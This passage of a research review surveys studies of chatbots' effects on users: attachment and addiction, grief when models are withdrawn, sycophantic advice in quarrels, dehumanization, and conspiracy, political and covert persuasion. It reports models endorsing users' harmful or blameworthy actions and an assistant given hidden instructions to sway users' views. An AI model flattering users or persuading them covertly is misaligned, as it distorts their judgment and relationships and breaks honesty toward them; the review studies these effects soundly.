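To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long study with the single-session study. People who had debated policy for a month had better emotional health than people who had talked to the AI once, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who had discussed their feelings for a month were about the same as the single-session group. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations miss a chance to improve emotional health rather than harm it. This comparison is much weaker because it is not randomised, and having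 a regular paid activity might itself have improved the mood of people in the month-long study. The paper also gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 around the 0.09, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

In the trial, a friendlier chatbot made people more attached but did not make them healthier. Neither study included people who never talked to the AI, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

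### Attachment, addiction or a useful tool

Psychologists disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word. De Freitas thinks it is, and finds some evidence among users of companion chatbots for all four signs that attachment theorists look for: a safe haven, a secure base, efforts to stay close, and distress when separated. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship, so the bond seems to depend heavily on the product and on who chooses it.

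According to *Human-AI attachment*, some scholars set a stricter standard and would speak of attachment only if a chatbot is both a safe haven and a secure base, as a parent or partner can be. The British trial cannot show whether chatbots meet that standard, because its attachment measures covered sadness, reliance, openness and feeling understood but not whether the chatbot made people bolder elsewhere.

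Psychologists also disagree about whether heavy users are addicted, mostly because they disagree about how to measure addiction. Many researchers treat heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, like gambling, and look for salience (the activity dominates someone's thoughts), tolerance (they need more and more of it) and withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol problems. They argue that a behaviour counts as an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of lost control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life, and that research on chatbots has not provided that evidence.

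Scales adapted from drug research can make usefulness look like addiction. A nurse who writes all her reports with ChatGPT will use it more as she finds new tasks for it, and will be irritated when it is down. On such a scale, this looks like tolerance and withdrawal. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 users that classified 76% of them as lightly to moderately dependent, a share so large that the label probably describes ordinary use.

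Some researchers still think the danger is real. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues report that some people develop addictive patterns that disrupt their daily lives, partly because chatbots grant almost any request at once. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose an addiction framework because clinicians have begun to see vulnerable people whose intense chatbot use reinforces harmful beliefs and, rarely, brings on psychotic symptoms. Such cases could be serious but too rare for a trial of 2,000 people to detect, though they do not show that heavy users in general are addicted.

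The evidence on either side is thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies of chatbot use and dependence and rated 16 as weaker evidence and 6 as moderate. Yan selected and rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have rated some differently.

Attachment and addiction may also affect different people. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and found that people who treated a chatbot as a soulmate tended to be strongly attached to it, while signs of addiction were more common when it acted as a coach or guardian. If that holds outside Reddit, a romantic bond with a chatbot is a poor guide to whether someone has lost control of their use.

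Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, suggests a way to distinguish attachment to a chatbot from problematic use. One person might feel close to a chatbot and grieve if it changed, but still put it away to sleep, work and see friends. Another might keep chatting despite wanting to do something else, lose sleep for weeks and become very distressed on trying to stop. Both are attached, but only the second has trouble adjusting their use. Lakhan proposes following people over time to see whether this inflexibility predicts later difficulties better than existing measures of dependence do. He accepts that the idea would add little if it doesn't.

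The British trial could hardly have detected this kind of inflexibility, because the researchers set the length of the conversations and participants had to stop after ten minutes at most. Kirk and colleagues are cautious about comparing chatbots with drugs, since a larger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, but the friendliest chatbot put people off. They suggest that chatbots might crowd out healthier activities, though five to ten minutes a day is unlikely to do so, and the trial found no loss of social health.

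### When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot

Two sudden product changes let researchers study people who had bonded with a chatbot over months or years, by comparing what users wrote before and after. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

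*Mourning the loss of AI companions*, published by De Freitas and three colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, compared users' reactions to two chatbot changes, one of them to Replika. According to Lakhan, the study drew on 54,861 online posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people in total. Both changes set off a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, showed more signs of poor mental health, and wrote more often that their companion's personality had gone. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as a partner or friend were more likely to show poor mental health and to want the old version back.

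These users had also lost a feature, in some cases one they had paid for, so they might have been angry in the way any customer would be. To separate grief from disappointment, the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their chatbot, a favourite app, a brand, a car, a video-game character, a voice assistant or a pet. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the chatbot than at losing the others. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. This is good evidence that they had a bond with the chatbot that customers do not usually have with products. However, their answers are predictions, and people tend to overestimate how long a loss will upset them.

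*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users reacted so strongly to GPT-4o's withdrawal that OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, before announcing that it would retire it in February 2026. In messages collected in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), some users mourned a particular individual. One believed that a companion called Rui existed only in GPT-4o and that no other model could be him. Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". The paper finds grief mixed with a sense of betrayal by OpenAI.

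Messages about losing a relationship with GPT-4o were a minority of the protest against its removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep the model by theme. Users' experiences with the model and their complaints about OpenAI's behaviour together made up 30% of the posts. The experiences included practical help and creative work as well as companionship and loss, so the posts in that group about a lost relationship must have been well under a third of the total. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which covers Japanese and English reactions, also includes both emotional and practical complaints. One Japanese user had "cried all morning", while an English-speaking user found the new model worse at reasoning.

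It is unclear what the mourners had lost. They called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared several generations of GPT models and concluded that they did not differ in empathy. If so, the mourners may have missed a familiar manner. Lakhan suggests testing this by comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant that is equally capable and has the same information about the user.

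Distress at losing a chatbot is not in itself a sign of addiction, since people also grieve for pets and for friends who move away. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after a sudden loss of digital support may be quite normal and may be a consumer protection issue, but warns that some users may also have symptoms like those of a behavioural addiction.

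Online posts cannot show how common either reaction is. Most chatbot users never post about it, and those who do are likely to be the most upset. Posts also cannot show how long the grief lasts, because people who get over it will probably stop posting. Researchers would have to question the same users repeatedly over the months after a change, including those who hardly noticed it.

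## How people treat one another after talking to chatbots

A chatbot could harm a friendship by persuading one friend that a quarrel was entirely the other's fault, even if the two spend as much time together as before. It could also change how someone sees strangers or how patient they are with a colleague. Researchers have looked for such effects in people who had just read flattering advice, watched a video of a dancing robot or received an unfair share of money from an AI. Most measured the effects within minutes, and the longest trial of flattering chatbots lasted three weeks.

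### Advice about a quarrel

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give only their own side, so a chatbot that tends to agree will tend to take that side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or irresponsible, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Another language model judged whether each reply was an endorsement.

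The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be the average difference in percentage points across the three sets of prompts. On the general requests, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, more than twice as often. The researchers chose only Reddit posts in which voters had blamed the writer, so the human rate there is zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful statements.

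These rates leave out replies that gave no clear verdict, and most replies to the requests for advice and the harmful statements gave none. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Assuming every model answered every prompt, a typical one explicitly endorsed about one harmful statement in ten, which is still a lot of bad advice but much less than 47%.

In one case described by the news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

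Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit voters had blamed in one of four conflicts. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour and wrote a message to the other person. They then used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Those who read an endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right and 1 to 1.3 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who read criticism.

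In the remaining experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up 1.03 points (25%) more convinced that they had been in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and 0.49 points (10%) less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were about half as large as those for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their real ones.

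The change in conviction was about 0.6 standard deviations and the change in willingness to make repairs was about 0.25, by a rough calculation from the reported intervals. Average willingness was still about 4.4 out of 7 after the flattering conversation, so most people were probably not opposed to making peace.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told a person had, but it swayed both groups equally. A warm, chatty style changed neither how much people trusted the reply nor how much it swayed them. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest". One possible reason flattery swayed people is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

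### What the critical chatbot contributed

The experiments compared praise with criticism and had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The result therefore shows that an ordinary chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one would, but not whether it leaves them surer than thinking the quarrel over alone would.

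Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattering chatbot answers with neutral ones in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who received flattering answers did not blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. In their three-week trial, users of a flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a chatbot that challenged them, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

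Another possible explanation is that neutral chatbots also flatter people a little. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. If so, comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one would underestimate the effect of flattery. The two teams also asked about different things, since someone can refuse to apologise without blaming the other person any more than before.

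All these outcomes are ratings and intentions, which often change more than behaviour does. In a 2006 review of 47 experiments, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that a change in intentions of 0.66 standard deviations led to a change in behaviour of 0.36. If the same ratio holds here, the live conversations would have reduced actual attempts at repair by about 0.14 standard deviations. The messages that participants wrote to the other person are somewhat closer to behaviour, and in them about 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of people who had received flattery. However, writing an apology for an experiment is easier than apologising to someone in person.

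### Whether friends would disagree

Strangers voting on Reddit can be blunt because they will never meet the person they are judging. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University published in *Science* in July 2026, accepts that the experiments on sycophantic AI establish cause and effect but questions their method and interpretation. According to Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng doubts that highly rated online comments or expert answers capture how people respond to each other in real life, where humans flatter one another too. Meng also warns that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users.

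Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison could be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral, and they got similar results using online crowdworkers' judgements. They agree that close friends might answer differently, but say nobody knows whether that would widen or narrow the gap.

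This affects how much harm a chatbot does when it takes a friend's place. If a woman's friends would have taken her side in a quarrel anyway, asking a chatbot instead may change little. But friends may know the person she quarrelled with, or ask a month later whether the two have made up. The dispute over the human baseline does not affect the experiments, which only compared one kind of reply with another.

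Meng's worry that people may prefer agreeable chatbots has some support. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold three short conversations with unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which one they would like to keep talking to. The flattering one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

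### Three weeks of flattery

A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can change what people expect from the people they confide in. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally discuss it with, then to talk it over with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.27). The second effect could spare friends from hearing about the same problem repeatedly, but it could also mean that a friend with useful advice never hears about it. Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

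In the trial with 1,364 Americans, the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that, at the end of their study, average satisfaction with real-world social contact was 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The gap is the same as if about one person in five in the flattering group had answered one point lower. Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people, but twelve conversations are too few to displace much of that time.

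This result is harder to interpret because the paper reports no satisfaction score for people who had no chatbot alongside the scores for the other two groups. People without a chatbot filled in only the surveys at the start and end. If they had scored 5.70, flattery would have made people less satisfied with their friends. If they had scored 5.51, flattery would have changed nothing and the neutral chatbot would have made people more satisfied. The paper does compare this group with chatbot users on emotional well-being. Chatbot users did slightly better, but Ibrahim and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

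Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had registered in advance but not as one of their four main outcomes. The flattering and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of those four: how well understood they felt by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how likely they were to rate themselves above average. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Steve Rathje and colleagues found an effect on self-ratings in short experiments. That effect may wear off when people go back to their ordinary lives between conversations. The drop in satisfaction needs to be replicated, because one exploratory result in a trial that measures many things could easily be a fluke.

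The remaining main outcome did change. Participants rated each week how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to people close to them. They usually preferred people close to them, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Participants also felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, but only by 0.13 points in the flattering group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

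Ibrahim and colleagues attribute 41% of the drop in satisfaction to this narrower gap. But they didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so a bad week with friends might have changed how someone rated both the friends and the chatbot.

### Seeing people as less human

Flattery could affect how people treat those they already know. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics and Ann McGill of the University of Chicago looked instead at strangers and employees. They argue that people may come to see less mind in each other when they see more of it in machines.

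Kim and McGill start from an effect that psychologists call assimilation. People who have just thought about a politician involved in a scandal trust politicians in general less, because the example affects their idea of the whole group. A machine that seems to have feelings may similarly come to mind as an example of something humanlike. But people still think it has less of a mind than humans do, so it lowers their idea of what humans are like. Kim and McGill call the result "assimilation-induced dehumanization". They expect apparent emotion to cause it more than intelligence does, because people regard feelings as the more essential part of being human.

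An example too extreme to belong to the group can also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call contrast. People judge their own athletic ability more harshly after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan, whom they treat as a standard rather than as someone like themselves. Kim and McGill predicted that a machine with obviously superhuman abilities would make people seem more human.

They tested this in five main experiments, whose results appear below. A higher dehumanisation score means people agreed more with statements describing humans in general as, for example, "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

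| People | What they saw or read about | Outcome | More emotional machine | Comparison machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 451 | The same two videos, with a description of an ordinary robot | Dehumanisation of people (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| | The same two videos, with a description of a robot that had X-ray and infrared vision | Dehumanisation of people (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
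| 651 | An AI therapist, a medical diagnosis program or a program that summarises surveys | Dehumanisation of people (1 to 7) | 3.12 | 2.92 (diagnosis), 2.86 (surveys) |
| 280 | An article about AI that understands emotions, or AI that doesn't | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| 331 | A virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotions, or one that summarises their details | Donated a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff | 37% | 50% |

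The harsh conditions in the experiment with 195 people were meal-replacement shakes instead of meals for factory workers, tiny capsule rooms for staff to live in, and wristbands that track warehouse workers' every movement. People who had watched the dancing robot were more willing to support all three, although the difference for the wristbands was not statistically significant.

Superhuman vision reversed the effect, as Kim and McGill had predicted, so that the dancing robot made people seem more human than the parkour robot did. This counts against the idea that people dehumanise others because they feel threatened by capable machines, since a more capable robot should then have increased dehumanisation. The results for the diagnosis program support the emphasis on emotion, because people believed it could think but not feel, and it did not lead them to dehumanise others.

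In the gift-card and donation experiments, participants also rated people and machines from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). An average person scored 78 among those who had read that AI understands emotions and 83 among those who had read that it doesn't. A human customer service worker scored 84 and 88 respectively. These differences are small, but the choices the two groups then made differed by 13 percentage points.

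Kim and McGill's analysis suggests that seeing people as less humanlike explains only a small part of the difference in choices. The path from seeing AI as more humanlike to seeing people as less humanlike had a coefficient of 0.04 in the gift-card experiment, compared with a total effect of 0.51, and 0.03 in the donation experiment, compared with 0.54. The coefficients come from different statistical models, so the comparison is rough, but the path seems to account for less than a tenth of the effect. Perhaps an article praising AI also makes people warmer towards technology companies, including Amazon. And if an assistant can soothe angry customers, people might conclude that staff need less help with their mental health.

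Several of the key results were also only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.036. Kim and McGill registered all their studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked favourable results. Even so, effects this close to the threshold often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment.

None of the participants in these five experiments talked to a chatbot. They watched a video or read a description and answered questions a few minutes later, and Kim and McGill claim only that this changed attitudes and behaviour "at least transiently". Their theory also makes no clear prediction about people who use chatbots every day. Today's chatbots respond fluently to emotion, which should make people seem less human, but they also write a page in seconds and recall far more facts than anyone can, which should make people seem more human. Which effect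 is stronger may depend on whether someone uses a chatbot as a confidant or as a research tool.

### Unfair treatment by an AI

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) used an economic game in which one player divides something and the other must accept the result. Participants first received an unfair share from either an AI or a human. They then played another round in which they decided how to divide money and could give up some of their own to punish a player who had acted selfishly. Economists regard such punishment as prosocial because the punisher pays to uphold a rule that benefits others.

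People were less likely to punish a selfish human if an AI, rather than another human, had treated them unfairly first. In the first experiment, with 499 people, 11.7% punished after unfair treatment by an AI, compared with 18.7% after unfair treatment by a human. The researchers then added a fair player to the second round, which probably explains why far more people punished in later experiments. The gap was about 10 percentage points among 401 people a year before the release of ChatGPT and about the same among 521 people a year after it, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to matter much. In the last experiment, 1,004 people received an unfair division of time instead of money before playing for real stakes, and 64% punished if the division came from an AI, compared with 77% if it came from a human.

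According to the researchers, people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, so they feel less need to see anyone punished. The researchers conclude that unfair AI can "desensitize" people to bad behaviour by humans. However, the experiments compared unfair AI only with unfair humans. Being cheated by a person may make people unusually keen to punish, in which case the unfair AI would not have changed their willingness to do so. Adding a group that had received a fair share, or that had skipped the first round, would help to show which explanation is right.

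The AI in these experiments only divided things up. If a chatbot apologised or argued that the division was fair, people might blame it more because it seemed more like a person, or they might blame it less because it was persuasive.

### Practising on something that seems conscious

Immanuel Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with humans too. Guingrich and Graziano, in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024), make a similar argument about chatbots, voice assistants and social robots. They think the important question is whether people treat an AI as conscious, so they set aside whether it is.

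According to one argument, people often automatically attribute a mind to things that look or talk like humans, using the same mental framework, or schema, that they use for other people. Being rude or kind to a chatbot would then strengthen habits that they later apply to humans. Users may also learn how to behave from the chatbot's example. If this is right, there could be reasons to regulate how people treat AI, or how companies design it, even if no AI can suffer.

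There is decent evidence that people attribute more mind to machines that look human. In one experiment that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 134 German speakers attributed more mind to a robot with a human face than to a text chatbot, whether the researchers had described the software as simple or sophisticated. The evidence that this changes how people treat one another is weaker. Guingrich and Graziano acknowledge that most research examines how people treat the machine itself, and that findings on how they treat other people afterwards are limited and sometimes indirect.

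If someone is kind to a chatbot that seems to have feelings, Guingrich and Graziano's theory would predict that they become kinder to people, because they are practising kindness on something they treat as a person. Kim and McGill's theory would predict that they see slightly less humanity in others, because the chatbot has become part of their idea of what a human is. Researchers could test which prediction is right by randomly varying both how emotional a chatbot seems and how users have to treat it, then measuring how participants behave towards a stranger.

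Guingrich and Graziano also assume that bad behaviour towards a chatbot is practice for behaving badly towards people. Research on anger gives little support to the alternative, that swearing at a chatbot might harmlessly let off steam and leave a man calmer with his children. In an experiment that the psychologist Brad Bushman published in 2002, angry people who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had provoked them became angrier and more aggressive than people who sat quietly.

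People's views of one chatbot do carry over to others to some extent. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people's views of their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot not designed for companionship. But the study did not randomly assign those views, and people who readily see a mind in one machine will probably see it in another. The finding is also not evidence about how they see other people. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika found no clear effect on social health, but its questions about friendships and support could have missed a change in manners.

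### Children and voice assistants

Years before ChatGPT, parents worried that children would carry rude habits over from machines to people, because voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa obey a child who barks an order as readily as one who says "please". In 2016 the technology investor Hunter Walk complained that his Amazon Echo was teaching his child that good manners were unnecessary. Two years later Amazon and Google introduced optional features that thanked or praised children who asked politely. Children are plausibly more vulnerable than adults, since they are still learning how to talk to people, but there has been little research on whether these habits do carry over.

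In 2021, Alexis Hiniker, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested whether children carry a habit learned from a talking machine over to people. They had 22 children aged five to ten talk to an animated character that sometimes slowed its speech and taught them to say "bungo" to speed it up. Most of the children then used the word when a parent spoke slowly to them, often as a shared joke, but few used it with a researcher they hardly knew. The habit carried over to people, but the children seemed to judge where it was acceptable. A made-up word is also more fun to repeat than an order without a "please", and the study was too small and short to show whether bossiness spreads in the same way.

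Nathan Burton and James Gaskin of Brigham Young University surveyed 274 young adult students for a 2019 paper and found no significant link between how politely they treated digital assistants and how they treated other people. The result is reassuring about adults, but it doesn't settle the question for children, because the students had formed their manners long before they owned a smart speaker. The survey could also have missed a weak effect, and people don't always judge their own rudeness accurately.

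To find out how assistants affect children's behaviour, researchers would have to randomly assign families to assistants that do or don't require good manners, then have teachers who don't know the assignment rate the children's behaviour over a school year. No such trial appears to exist. The older assistants mostly answered in a sentence or two, so even good evidence about them might not apply to chatbots that hold long conversations and seem to have moods.

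### Months rather than minutes

Researchers have not yet shown that any change in how people treat each other lasts after they stop talking to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues ended their surveys when the conversations ended, and Cheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone later apologised.

A short-term effect of talking to a chatbot might fade because people keep meeting one another. A woman who has come to see strangers as slightly more mechanical will soon meet a bus driver who jokes with her. But the effect might build up in someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel, because the chatbot agrees with them each time. The people they quarrel with would notice the change in their behaviour, and might become less willing to make peace themselves.

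The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial designed to follow people for several months, part of a project running from January to December 2026. The researchers plan to track how different uses of language models change what people expect of others and how they judge them. They suspect that as chatbots become more knowledgeable and better at responding to emotion, other people may seem less capable or valuable by comparison. They will also test whether these changes affect how willing people are to help or harm others.

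Many assistants have female names or voices, and people usually give them orders and receive agreeable answers. In one part of the project, researchers will study whether this reinforces stereotypes about women by comparing how chatbots of different apparent genders affect people's beliefs about women and men.

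## Lasting changes in belief and trust

Researchers have measured how chatbots change many beliefs, from stereotypes about women and opinions on welfare policy to the conviction that the world is a computer simulation. A chatbot might change someone's mind in one persuasive conversation, or pass on a small bias over hundreds of exchanges, too slowly for the person to notice. A user and a chatbot might also keep confirming a false idea to each other until the user can no longer doubt it. Researchers have measured the duration of these changes only for single conversations.

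### What remains after one conversation

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. Belief in this group fell by about 20% on average and had not gone back up two months later.

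A conversation may not be necessary to lower belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which people started at about 80 on a 100-point scale of belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who talked to the AI and by 1.4 in the control group. A single message tailored to the person, with no chance to reply, lowered belief by 10.3 points relative to the control group, nearly four-fifths of the conversation's effect. The arguments therefore seem to matter much more than any rapport with the chatbot.

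The benefit hardly spreads to other theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes chatbot dialogues about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, followed by a later survey. By changing people's beliefs about Kirk, the dialogues lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by about 1.2 points, and in theories about a shooting at a Latter-day Saint church by 0.8. For the church shooting, the rest of the estimated effect raised belief by 0.6 points, so the total was close to zero. Even the small indirect effects are uncertain, because the study randomized who talked to the chatbot but could not randomize who was convinced by it.

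Shifts in political opinion after talking to a chatbot can fade substantially within a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o reportedly moved opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and 36% to 42% of that effect, or about four points, remained one month later.

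It isn't clear why conspiracy beliefs stayed weaker while political opinions moved back. Perhaps someone who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has no reason to believe it again, whereas people keep hearing arguments for their political opinions from friends and the news. The experiments also differed in participants and questions, so this is only a guess.

A longer-lasting change in belief may not make the belief more accurate. Models were most persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

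### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Those participants had agreed to discuss a political issue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that persuasion spread thinly over many sessions is harder to detect, and that research has focused on manipulation within a single session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested gradual persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

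Researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features of a commercial assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, 3,160 people used either an ordinary assistant or one with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The persuasive assistant was instructed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. At the end, some users of the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

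Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.00 to 0.07), while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift about 1 voter in 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the open conversation would shift about 21.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If that effect faded as fast as the changes in opinion in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

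The hidden arguments had so little effect partly because they rarely came up. About 3.4% of conversations in the persuasion group mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the assistant brought it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

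The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not clearly shift more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time. These results count against the idea that small nudges from a chatbot steadily add up, at least for this topic and at this level of exposure.

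The effects of the nudges seem to have faded. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had done so in the previous week. But people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. A side experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers paid all participants to discuss social media and randomly gave some of them a chatbot that praised it. That chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

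A company could probably do more than the researchers did, such as training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, or slanting its answers on many subjects at once. But even with the researchers' milder approach, users were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

### Learning a machine's bias

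People can also absorb a bias from an AI that makes no attempt to persuade them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this with a task in which people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" 50% of the time.

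Fifty people did the task first and answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The program enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and a program trained on inconsistent answers can match more of them by favouring the more common one. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with the same slight lean towards "sad", it reproduced the lean without enlarging it.

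Another fifty people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could change their minds. Their first answers show what they learned from the program. These were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the program was involved, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last, so people had taken on most of the program's bias in a single session.

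People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers labelled the program's answers as a person's, or a person's as the program's, participants became more biased, but less than when the program's answers were labelled correctly. Participants therefore seem to have become more biased partly because the program's bias was consistent and partly because people respect machines.

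A simple rule describes this kind of learning:

new bias = old bias + *k* × (AI's bias − old bias)

Here *k* is the share of the remaining gap that a person closes in each block, and bias is the number of percentage points above 50. The program's bias was 15.3 points, and the participants' bias rose from 0.7 to 11.4. If there were ten blocks of 30 trials, like the earlier blocks, the rise fits a *k* of about 0.14. The rule then predicts that people would answer "more sad" 57.2% of the time on average, close to the 56.3% that Glickman and Sharot observed.

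With a fixed AI, the bias levels off, since people cannot become more biased than the program they are learning from. The bias compounds only if the AI also learns from the people it has influenced. Engineers might, for example, retrain the program after every block so that it always multiplies people's current bias by five, as it did in the experiment. If people moved 14% of the way toward the program's bias in each block, their own bias would grow by a factor of 1 + 0.14 × (5 − 1), or 1.56, per block.

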